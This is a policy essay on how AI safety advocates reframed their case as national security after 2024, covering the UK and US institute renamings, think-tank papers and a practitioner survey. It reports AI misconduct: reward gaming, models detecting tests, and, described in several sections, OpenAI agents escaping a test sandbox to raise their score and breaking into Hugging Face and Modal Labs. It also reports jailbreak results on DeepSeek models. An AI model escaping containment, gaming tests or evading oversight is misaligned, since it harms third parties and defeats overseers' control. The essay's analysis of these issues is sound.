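# AI safety advocates and the move to national-security arguments after 2024

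## What changed after 2024, and who changed it

AI safety advocates are people and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including think tanks, campaign groups, funders and some staff of the companies that build it. In 2023 most of them asked governments to restrain those companies. After 2024 many turned to security framing, which means arguing for AI policy as a way to protect the nation from adversaries and attacks. They wrote more about competition with China, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and about export controls, which legally limit the supply of goods such as advanced chips to other countries. In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes. Some observers think the advocates kept their influence by adapting, while others think they gave up their original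 goals.

The best-known document of the original agenda is an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published it on 22 March 2023, and the institute's website lists 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree quickly. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of compute (the specialised chips and data centres that AI needs), independent audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. In April the institute's *Policymaking In The Pause* turned these requests into proposals for lawmakers, including compulsory outside audits and rules on access to compute. In July *Frontier AI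 Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, with duties to register and report and a regulator able to enforce them. Advocates also wanted agreement between countries, and the institute sent the British prime minister its *Recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* before the November meeting. Much of this came from a fear of loss of control, meaning harm that arises because an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and nobody can correct it.

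### Safety and security

In this debate, safety is about harm from a faulty system. Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu give a small example in *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank. Researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, using the judgments of people who watched it through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it looked as if it were grasping. The training had rewarded the wrong behaviour, though nobody had attacked the system or meant any harm.

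Security deals with harm from an adversary. If a criminal gets a model to write code for an attack on a hospital's computers, that is a security problem, even though the model may be working as designed. Harm that a person causes by using an AI system as a tool is called misuse.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A government can counter an adversary by keeping dangerous models out of reach, guarding them against theft and catching the culprit. None of that helps with a model that its lawful owner has trained badly. As CNAS points out, many of the same tools can detect a model that an enemy has tampered with and a model that has gone wrong by itself, and the two may behave alike. But the second problem can arise without an enemy, and it may get worse as models become more capable.

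### What the two governments wrote

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the first renaming at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, when the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists examples of the risks in scope: using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech were out of scope. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and study, among other things, how to stop abusers from generating images of children. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation.

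Every danger on that list involves people misusing AI. Kyle spoke of people who would turn AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", and the release doesn't mention a model escaping its makers' control. Yet Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. Hogarth was only partly right, because the institute had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, as Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. The institute dropped its work on social harms, which had never been the main concern of safety advocates.

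Loss of control reappeared ten days later in Kyle's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to Parliament of 24 February. The minister warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He took the point from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and added that the institute would be "critical to this mission". Kyle (2025) repeated the warning in a letter of the same date to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, and classed the danger as a future security risk. He also told her that the bias work had moved to other programmes in the department.

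So the British government used "security" more broadly than the distinction above allows, to cover any AI risk grave enough to threaten the country, whether or not an enemy was behind it. The institute also continued to provide part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose title still uses "safety".

The American text leaves less room for concern about loss of control. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says that CAISI will make voluntary agreements with developers and test for capabilities that might endanger national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity,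 and chemical weapons". It does not mention loss of control. The word "demonstrable" matters because the evidence for loss of control in mid-2025 came mostly from staged experiments, so an official could leave the subject out on that ground without arguing that the danger was unreal.

Much of the new mandate concerned foreign countries. CAISI would compare American systems with those of adversaries and search adversaries' systems for backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker) and "other covert, malicious behavior". That phrase would also describe a model with the wrong goals, but the U.S. Department of Commerce applied it only to adversaries' products. CAISI would also represent the United States abroad in opposing other governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Advocates in 2023 had hoped that governments would agree on common rules.

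Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had come in "under the guise of national security". His remarks should have worried anyone who thought national security was a reliable argument, because officials who disliked rules for AI companies could evidently oppose them even when they were justified on those grounds.

### Who changed their argument, and who did not

Ministers chose these names. Neither announcement credits safety advocates with the idea, and Kraus attributes the wider retreat from "safety" to other causes: the Trump administration's influence, competition between states, pressure from industry, and AI's growing record of useful results. The G7 leaders' statement on AI in June 2025 also omitted the word "safety". Part of the retreat began before Donald Trump's election, as France joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose European rules for general-purpose models.

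The word "safety" had become a liability in Washington, where some Republicans took "AI safety" to be a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, days before Kyle spoke in Munich. This may be why the British government took such care in its release to disown work on bias and speech.

Some advocates changed their pitch, and a few explained why. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration* appeared after the American election of November 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. It predicted that national-security interests, followed by economic ones, would dominate any regulation of AI for the next four years, and advised safety projects to "lean into" the aims they shared with national security. For example, closer monitoring of the chip supply chain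 would make smuggling to China harder and build the government's capacity to oversee AI. The post also suggested that the Department of Defense might in time become a key ally, partly because Republicans were less likely to cut its budget than that of a civilian agency.

The advice included limits on what to ask for. The writers judged that treaties devoted purely to AI safety were unlikely to succeed under Trump, and they put the proposals of PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a halt to AI development, in that category. They said new projects should at minimum not push for anything "explicitly counter" to American security and economic interests. The writers presented this as tactics, and they still hoped to reduce existential risk. But a pause and an international agreement were among advocates' main demands in 2023, so anyone who followed the advice closely would have had to stop asking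 for them.

Other groups kept writing about the old fear of an AI system that acts against its makers, but described it in security terms. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, lists "Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk" among the 2026 publications on its *Global Policy* page. Security officers use "insider risk" to mean the danger from a disloyal employee. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, is subtitled "Indications & Warning", the intelligence services' term for signs that an attack is coming. The paper's severity scale runs up to Level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work.

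Others had been making national-security arguments for years. Jason Matheny, a former head of the American intelligence agencies' research-funding body, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019. Most of its initial money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded a good deal of AI safety research. Matheny later advised the White House on technology and national security, and in 2022 he became president of RAND, a long-established defence research institute. In October 2022, five months before the pause letter, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China on grounds of military competition.

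Even earlier, in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, warned that the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates". Danzig accepted the military's reasons for seeking superior technology but denied that superiority amounts to security. He argued that deterrence discourages attacks but does not prevent accidents, and that rivals soon copy new weapons and may take less care with them. He considered keeping a human "in the loop" a weak and weakening safeguard. He therefore urged Washington to work with its opponents on shared controls, reporting systems and treaties. Danzig was making a security case to military and intelligence officials for work on loss of control and for international cooperation, both of which advocates later sought.

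### Misaligned AI as a military problem

The later CNAS paper, *Off Target*, published on 24 March 2026, makes the case at length. It starts from the AI strategy that the Department of Defense adopted in January 2026, which accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the objectives that people intend. *Off Target* agrees that the urgency is appropriate, but argues that alignment will increasingly determine what the armed forces can do with the models they buy.

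Their argument starts with software failures that any officer would recognise. In 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi Scud through, and 28 American soldiers died at Dhahran. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Failures like these led to decades of investment in testing, which has worked fairly well for ordinary software because engineers can trace the rules that the program follows. A neural network learns from data, and its behaviour emerges from as many as trillions of numbers, so engineers have no such rules to trace.

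The authors then distinguish misalignment from unreliability. An unreliable targeting system gets better as its capabilities improve, but one that has learned to pick the wrong targets gets better at finding them. Ordinary testing may not reveal the difference. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course, so getting the coin and going right produced identical scores. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right.

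Good test results are also weaker evidence than they look, because newer models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. On some evaluations for misalignment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more.

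On this account, war makes alignment harder because it creates situations that nobody trained the models for, and an enemy will try to create more of them. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but an army needs a system that can keep secrets, deceive and support the use of force, and that does so only when authorised. This part of the case rests more on reasoning than on measurement. The authors concede that there has been little research on whether military settings make misaligned behaviour more likely, and that the worst behaviour so far had appeared in experiments, not in ordinary use.

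The CNAS paper concludes that safety is a competitive asset. It argues that lack of trust will replace lack of capability as what holds back military AI, and that the advantage will go to "whoever can deploy systems they can actually rely on". It recommends that CAISI add alignment to its areas of work, which would fill the gap left by Lutnick's announcement, and that agencies run exercises in which a team plays the part of a model working against its operators. It also calls for federal research money, ways to verify how a developer trained a model, and purchases from at least two independent developers.

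The recommendations make the government a customer, a tester or a funder, and none of them would slow development or impose general safety rules on developers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the paper, so the foundation that helped start CSET in 2019 was still funding this kind of work seven years later. CNAS has since published *Sovereign Agents*, a report on "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control".

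### What security practitioners think

In October 2025 IST and the Future of Life Institute, the organiser of the pause letter, began a project to study whether such arguments find a willing audience. They wanted to know how people in national security judge the risks of advanced AI and how much risk they would accept. *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* describes the project, and the results appeared in September 2026.

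For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) invited 350 people to take a survey and received 111 complete responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 percent had worked or still worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The team recruited this convenience sample through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered each person $150. The team acknowledges that the sample may overrepresent people who already regard AI risk as important.

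When asked for the three greatest AI threats to national security, 72 percent of respondents included misuse by adversaries, for instance with biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next at 51 percent. Thirty-nine percent chose humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems, the same share that chose weaknesses in the cybersecurity of AI systems.

The median respondent put the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 percent. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), incorrectly reports that 33 percent of respondents expected loss of control. The full report gives 33 percent as the median probability.

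A separate question was about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050. Only 26 percent of respondents gave that a probability of 10 percent or higher, and a majority put human extinction below 1 percent. Many of them must therefore have imagined a loss of control that falls well short of mass death, so their 33 percent should not be read as a forecast of disaster.

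The most quotable result is also the least reliable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 61 percent of respondents rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they thought society should accept, but this counts only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. The 61 percent amounts to about 34 people, fewer than a third of the full sample, and includes those whose estimate and limit merely fell in the same range.

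The respondents' policy views were closer to those in the CNAS paper than to those of the 2023 signatories. They rated testing and evaluation the most effective protection against catastrophic risk and international coordination the least effective, although 61 percent favoured arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons. On speed versus safety, 38 percent chose a balance, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. Only 10 percent would prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading laboratories are trying to build.

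Journalists used both vocabularies to report these results. Cybersecurity Dive led with slow responses and inadequate legal frameworks for AI-driven threats. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) put loss of control in its headline. If anything, the survey's timing probably lowered the numbers. It closed on 15 July, and in the following weeks OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute each disclosed incidents in which models had broken out of their limits and acted against real systems.

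The Future of Life Institute, which had a part in the survey, shows how hard it is to sort advocates into those who changed and those who did not. By 2026 it employed Hamza Chaudhry as its lead for AI and national security, and he responded to the survey results by calling for AI to be treated "as a core national security priority". It had also held meetings on biological, cyber and nuclear risks with the Federation of American Scientists, which produced the federation's *Converging Risks*. Yet in 2025 the institute had organised a statement that went further than the pause letter. By the institute's count, 134,015 people signed the statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

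## Adaptation or concession: the two readings

### The case for adaptation

*AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, an essay Anton Leicht wrote after the Paris AI summit in February 2025, argues that the methods that had served safety advocates well in 2023 no longer worked. In 2023 politicians knew that they didn't understand AI, so they welcomed experts who could explain it, and the experts delivered their warnings along with the explanation. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met prominent advocates several times and later founded the UK institute and hosted the first AI Safety Summit. AI was also not yet a partisan issue, so an advocate could talk to a conservative about national security and to a liberal about the power of technology companies.

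Both advantages had gone by 2025. Politicians now thought they understood AI, and in Washington "AI safety" had a reputation as a Biden-era attempt to regulate the industry. The experts were also known for the sides they had taken, largely in the bitter public dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. As Leicht points out, a congressional aide could find out which side an expert had taken with one web search, and in a polarised capital that was enough to discredit many of them. Democrats had not campaigned on AI safety and did little to defend it after the election, so the cause suffered for its association with the party while getting almost no support from it.

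If Leicht is right, advocates who kept using the old language would have reached fewer and fewer people. The advice on the Effective Altruism Forum about working with a Republican administration was a response to that problem, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that lobbies for AI rules, is an example of that response in practice. When Britain renamed its institute, ARI's president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, said that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on", in a statement that MacKenzie published as *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. Four months later, in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Carson welcomed the American change as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The release also traced the government's work on frontier AI back to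 Donald Trump's first term, which gave Republicans a reason to think of it as theirs. The trade publication FedScoop also judged that the American body's main role was more or less the same.

Supporters of the change can add that advocates had always worried about weapons and hacking. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues listed both as dangers of frontier models, along with the evasion of human control. An institute that tests for any of these dangers needs access to models before their release, technical staff whom the companies respect, and a great deal of compute. It can use the same resources to test for deception.

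An accident in July 2026 illustrates the overlap. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, which is mainly a question about misuse. To get a higher score, the agents escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The test for misuse also exposed a loss of control, but it did so because the agents acted conspicuously. A model that hid its aims could do well or badly on a hacking test without revealing anything about those aims.

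Leicht argues that advocates needed more than a new vocabulary. If "Paulus, head of AI security" lobbies Congress for the same limits as "Saulus, head of AI safety", Leicht predicts, people will soon notice that they are the same man. Leicht wanted advocates to change their demands before their name, and asked which of their 2023 recommendations they were willing to give up. Adding secure data centres and tough export controls to the old list had not removed the political baggage. The best-argued case for adaptation therefore implies that advocates had to make some real concessions, and the dispute is partly about which ones were acceptable.

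### The case that it was a concession

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, objected on the day of the British announcement. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) argued that focusing only on misuse is like worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not whether it is sound. The group said that AI systems had already deceived people strategically and resisted being shut down, and that a malfunction could be devastating if governments and companies put such systems in charge of water supplies, electricity grids or financial markets.

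The group didn't care much about the name. It said Washington could copy the British rebranding as long as the American institute worked on both misuse and faults in the systems. Kyle's statement to Parliament ten days later nominally met that condition, but the American announcement in June did not.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West make a harsher argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. They think AI safety organisations, together with the laboratories, have helped weaken the standards armed forces use to judge whether a system is safe to use.

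Their argument starts with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, pioneered modern risk analysis, in which engineers estimate how likely a technology is to kill people and society decides, through its representatives and regulators, how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power, Starr proposed a limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers could check a design against such a limit, and the United States kept to this approach during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

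Governments have not agreed on any such threshold for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers and safety organisations have used their own judgments instead, and have justified them by citing a race with China and speculative threats to human existence. If losing the race is the worst thing that can happen, many faults in a military system begin to look acceptable.

In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that Google DeepMind uses the term for something that helps set targets, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target set beforehand. Other developers promise that their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving a probability. By comparison, the strictest grade on the engineering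 scale that the paper reproduces allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

Using safety terms loosely leads to less rigorous testing. Developers measure a model's general capabilities and probe it for harmful outputs, whereas military engineers are supposed to test a system for the job it will do, in the conditions where it will do it. Aviation authorities, similarly, certify a specific aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. An officer who reads that a model has a safety case may assume that it meets the military standard and approve it. The armed forces then acquire systems that fail in unmeasured ways and give enemies new vulnerabilities to exploit, so cutting corners to win the race with China weakens the side that does it. Khlaaf and Myers West count the UK institute among the bodies that have taken this loose approach.

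They even trace Vance's remark about hand-wringing to the change in terminology. In the same speech, Vance praised reliable power plants, which owe their reliability to safety engineering. In their view, the remark made sense only to an audience for whom "safety" had come to mean speculation about AI's intentions.

This criticism of the tests is persuasive, and CNAS concedes part of it by calling for better military testing. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing about who is to blame. They treat "AI safety" proponents as a group that wants rapid military adoption. That description fits an article they cite, co-written by Anthropic's chief executive, on keeping America's AI advantage, but it does not fit the people who campaigned for a pause and compulsory audits. Khlaaf and Myers West also describe autonomous misbehaviour as speculative, which has become harder to defend since OpenAI's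 agents broke into Hugging Face.

Khlaaf (2025) was more cautious about the British institute's new name. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the weaknesses of AI in defence, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear systems before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluators, insulated from industry partnerships.

In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) also worry mainly about closeness to industry. Carvão, a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, and his co-authors, two Harvard students, read the American renaming as a move from public accountability to speed. They note that OpenAI had asked in March 2025 for the institute to become a single "front door" to the government. They also analysed 10,068 public comments on the administration's AI plan.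 Almost 94 percent of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41 percent of submissions from big technology companies favoured acceleration.

People who answer a government consultation select themselves, so these figures don't measure public opinion. The "front door" description is also weaker evidence of change than it seems, because FedScoop describes the old institute as industry's point of contact too. The stated purpose did change. As Carvão and colleagues say, the original institute's founders started from the premise that beneficial AI depends on safety.

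No single remedy would satisfy all these critics. If the British institute published excellent research on models that deceive their makers, the Center for AI Policy would have much of what it wanted, and it had conceded that the merit of preventing bias "can be debated". Khlaaf and Myers West would still object that nobody had set an acceptable number of deaths or tested a targeting system for its actual use. Carvão and colleagues would get some of the long-term safety research they want, but not fairness or a say for the public. Safety advocates could therefore keep most of their agenda if the work on bias and present-day harms ended, while other people would lose most of theirs.

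### The charge that security was a cover

Some opponents of AI rules think advocates conceded nothing and hid their old agenda behind a new justification. Howard Lutnick, for example, complained about regulation "under the guise of national security." NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, had used almost the same words in January 2025 about the Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule, which limited chip exports worldwide. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, wrote in the company's statement that the rule was "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure" and would do nothing for American security.

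NVIDIA was blunter by September, when Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them abroad. A company spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the earlier rule had been "based on doomer science fiction" (*'Doomer science fiction'*, 2025). "Doomer" is a hostile name for someone who fears that AI will destroy humanity. In November David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, blamed the public's distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he portrayed as a billion-dollar plot, according to Roytburg (2025).

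Some evidence supports the charge. The Forum post had backed chip monitoring partly as a step towards government oversight of AI. Carson supported the GAIN AI Act as a win for "economic competitiveness and national security", and the statement Gizmodo quoted was so free of safety language that the site called ARI a lobbying group for the AI industry.

But a second motive doesn't make an argument false, and many people without that motive make the same one. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) endorses a bill that would let Congress review exports of AI chips to China and other adversaries. FDD Action is the lobbying arm of a hawkish foreign-policy group, and the bill's lead sponsor and six original co-sponsors are all Republicans. The national security establishment praised the bill, according to Lawfare, while Sacks criticised it. NVIDIA had a motive of its own, since it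 had sales to protect. The charge fits some advocates' reasons for backing chip controls, but it doesn't explain why so many China hawks wanted them.

### Safety language in 2026

In the summer of 2026 much of the original agenda returned to public debate, and employees of the leading laboratories did a lot to bring it back. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It had 1,224 signatures the next day and 1,324 when Willison (2026) counted them on 2 August. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it.

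The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The warning and the request cover three of advocates' four demands from 2023, those on loss of control, slower development and international cooperation, but omit the fourth, binding rules on developers.

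Oddly, the open letter that the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* doesn't use the word "safety". It refers to "security measures" and "oversight", and to "pacing" where the 2023 letter had demanded a pause. It doesn't mention China or weapons either. The signatories wanted the option to slow down later but did not call for a slowdown now. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and right because it won signatures that a franker letter would have lost. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, accused the letter's drafters of "softpedaling" and asked what good security measures would be against machines that can improve themselves.

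Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording. By one early tally, only about 4 percent of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed it (1,095 of about 26,000), though senior researchers were over-represented among them.

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and others in asking Senate leaders for the missing rules. Their letter described the risks of advanced AI as catastrophic and "plausibly existential", and mentioned national security only once, in passing. They called for enforceable government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. ARI, Carson's group, had praised the new American institute fifteen months earlier without asking for any of this. A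 defender of adaptation could say that ARI had kept its place in the debate until it could press for these rules, while Sacks could say that the letter revealed what ARI had wanted all along.

LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that in September Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. Cruz had earlier attacked federal AI safety standards as a "woke" plan to control speech. In a letter two weeks later, as Trump met Xi Jinping, members of the House's bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) urged the president to coordinate with China on AI safety, including testing and incident reporting, and asked for clear consequences for AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure.

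On 19 November House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). A caucus is an informal group with no power to make law, and this one promises "targeted" solutions that won't endanger innovation. But its founders included "safety" in its name seventeen months after the Commerce Department removed the word from the institute's name.

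There is evidence that the old language of safety was never unusable. In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on the laboratories to coordinate the pace of development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). California and New York had passed their laws in 2025, when the word "safety" was supposedly politically toxic. Leicht had advised against fights of this kind, expecting them to achieve little and to make the movement look more partisan. Days before Lutnick's announcement, Trump administration officials were also planning to keep the word in the institute's name and call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

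In Congress, though, the incidents seem to have been decisive. The caucus's founders cited the Hugging Face break-in and similar escapes by Anthropic's models as reasons for starting it, and LaCasse reports that the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher largely motivated the Senate bill. Leicht had conceded that an accident might change the politics but thought it reckless to wait for one. It helped that these accidents were computer break-ins, which legislators can understand without a theory of misaligned AI. In its announcement, the caucus mentions loss of control alongside misuse and national security, and in its one-page summary it warns at length about hackers who use AI. Plain safety language had worked in some states all along, but when it returned in Washington it was combined with a security argument.

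### What the two readings predict

If the change was an adaptation, the institutes should have continued to study loss of control under their new names. Their security work should have brought them money, staff and early access to models, and governments should have begun to base obligations for developers on their findings. If it was a concession, loss-of-control research should have shrunk as the institutes turned to the dangers on the 2025 lists, testing should have stayed voluntary, and officials should have been suspicious mostly of foreign models. Khlaaf and Myers West's argument separately implies that even a busy and well-funded institute would go on measuring general capabilities while armed forces bought models that nobody had tested for their actual use.

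The readings also differ about export controls. If the move to national-security arguments was an adaptation, it would have given advocates a justification that even officials hostile to "safety" accepted, so the controls should have held. But a case based on the national interest depends on the government's view of that interest, and a president who decides that selling chips serves it better can use the same argument to relax the limits.

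The fairest test for the institutes is the period before July 2026, because after the break-ins almost any government testing body would have paid more attention to loss of control, whatever it was called.

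## What the renamed institutes did next

### The British institute

The British institute's work before July 2026 mostly fits the adaptation reading. On its website, the AI Security Institute gives seven examples of its research areas. Two deal with misuse: how much models help with cyberattacks, and how well safeguards prevent abuse. Three deal with loss of control: whether systems behave as intended, how to oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned, and whether models can copy themselves, manipulate people or otherwise evade attempts to control them. The remaining two are AI's influence on people's views and society's ability to cope as AI spreads. The list doesn't show how the institute divides its money, but it includes loss of control, which Kyle's Munich announcement left out.

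The grants are firmer evidence. In summer 2025, a few months after the renaming, the institute announced a fund for alignment research. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The stated reason is that without this research, future systems may operate "in ways we cannot fully understand or control". Ministers announced the first awards on 20 February 2026, five months before the break-ins, so the break-ins can't have prompted the grants.

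Some of that money came from foreign and private sources. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's share at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, and lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as contributors too. Some of the companies whose models the institute tests are therefore paying for research that it organises. Khlaaf had asked for evaluators insulated from industry partnerships, and this arrangement doesn't meet that standard, although giving a grant to a university mathematician is very different from judging OpenAI's next model. The fund may also have been a one-off. In February the government promised a second round, but the project's website now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely and points researchers to other grants.

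The institute has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and leading developers let it test models before release. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and Yoshua Bengio sits on its advisory board. Supporters of the change said a security institute would attract these resources.

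In October 2026, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same package included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. The government spoke of "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed keeping the country safe from threats alongside economic growth. But this was three months after the OpenAI break-in, so the institute would probably have received a large increase that autumn even if it had still been called the AI Safety Institute.

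Some of the AI Security Institute's research concerns risks that don't require an adversary. The institute studies how AI systems could sway people's views and reduce their autonomy, a research area it calls human influence. A foreign government could use AI this way, but so could a charity or political party acting within the law.

Under its new name, the institute dropped its work on bias and added a criminal misuse team, but otherwise changed its scientific work very little. Advocates who cared mainly about loss of control lost almost nothing from the change.

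The record on binding rules is much weaker. The institute attributes its early access to models to "close collaborations with AI companies" and says that it supports their safety decisions. It does not claim any power to demand a model or delay a release. It can reach the top of government, but advice to a prime minister does not bind developers. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day. The government's website also lists the institute under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, although the institute's own site still lists it under the science department.

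Khlaaf and Myers West also correctly predicted that even a well-funded institute would go on studying what frontier models can do in general. None of the institute's seven research areas consists of testing a military system for the particular job it will do.

### The American institute

CAISI's instructions to examine adversaries' systems led to its best-known early publication. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). On software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20 percent more problems than the best Chinese one.

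The gap was wider on security. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

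The comparison is open to reasonable objections. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can put filters around it, while anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without filters, so some of the gap reflects how the companies distribute their products. The political test covered Chinese narratives but not American ones. And to a safety advocate, a model's obedience to a criminal is weak evidence of whether it would act against its makers. Still, the publication fits the prediction that a security institute would be suspicious mostly of foreign models.

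Yet CAISI also got more access to American models than its predecessor had. Under Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the government test major models before and after release, though the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not require public results or include every leading company. In spring 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access as well, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The adaptation reading therefore fits what happened in Washington on access, but it fits much less well on money, leadership and openness.

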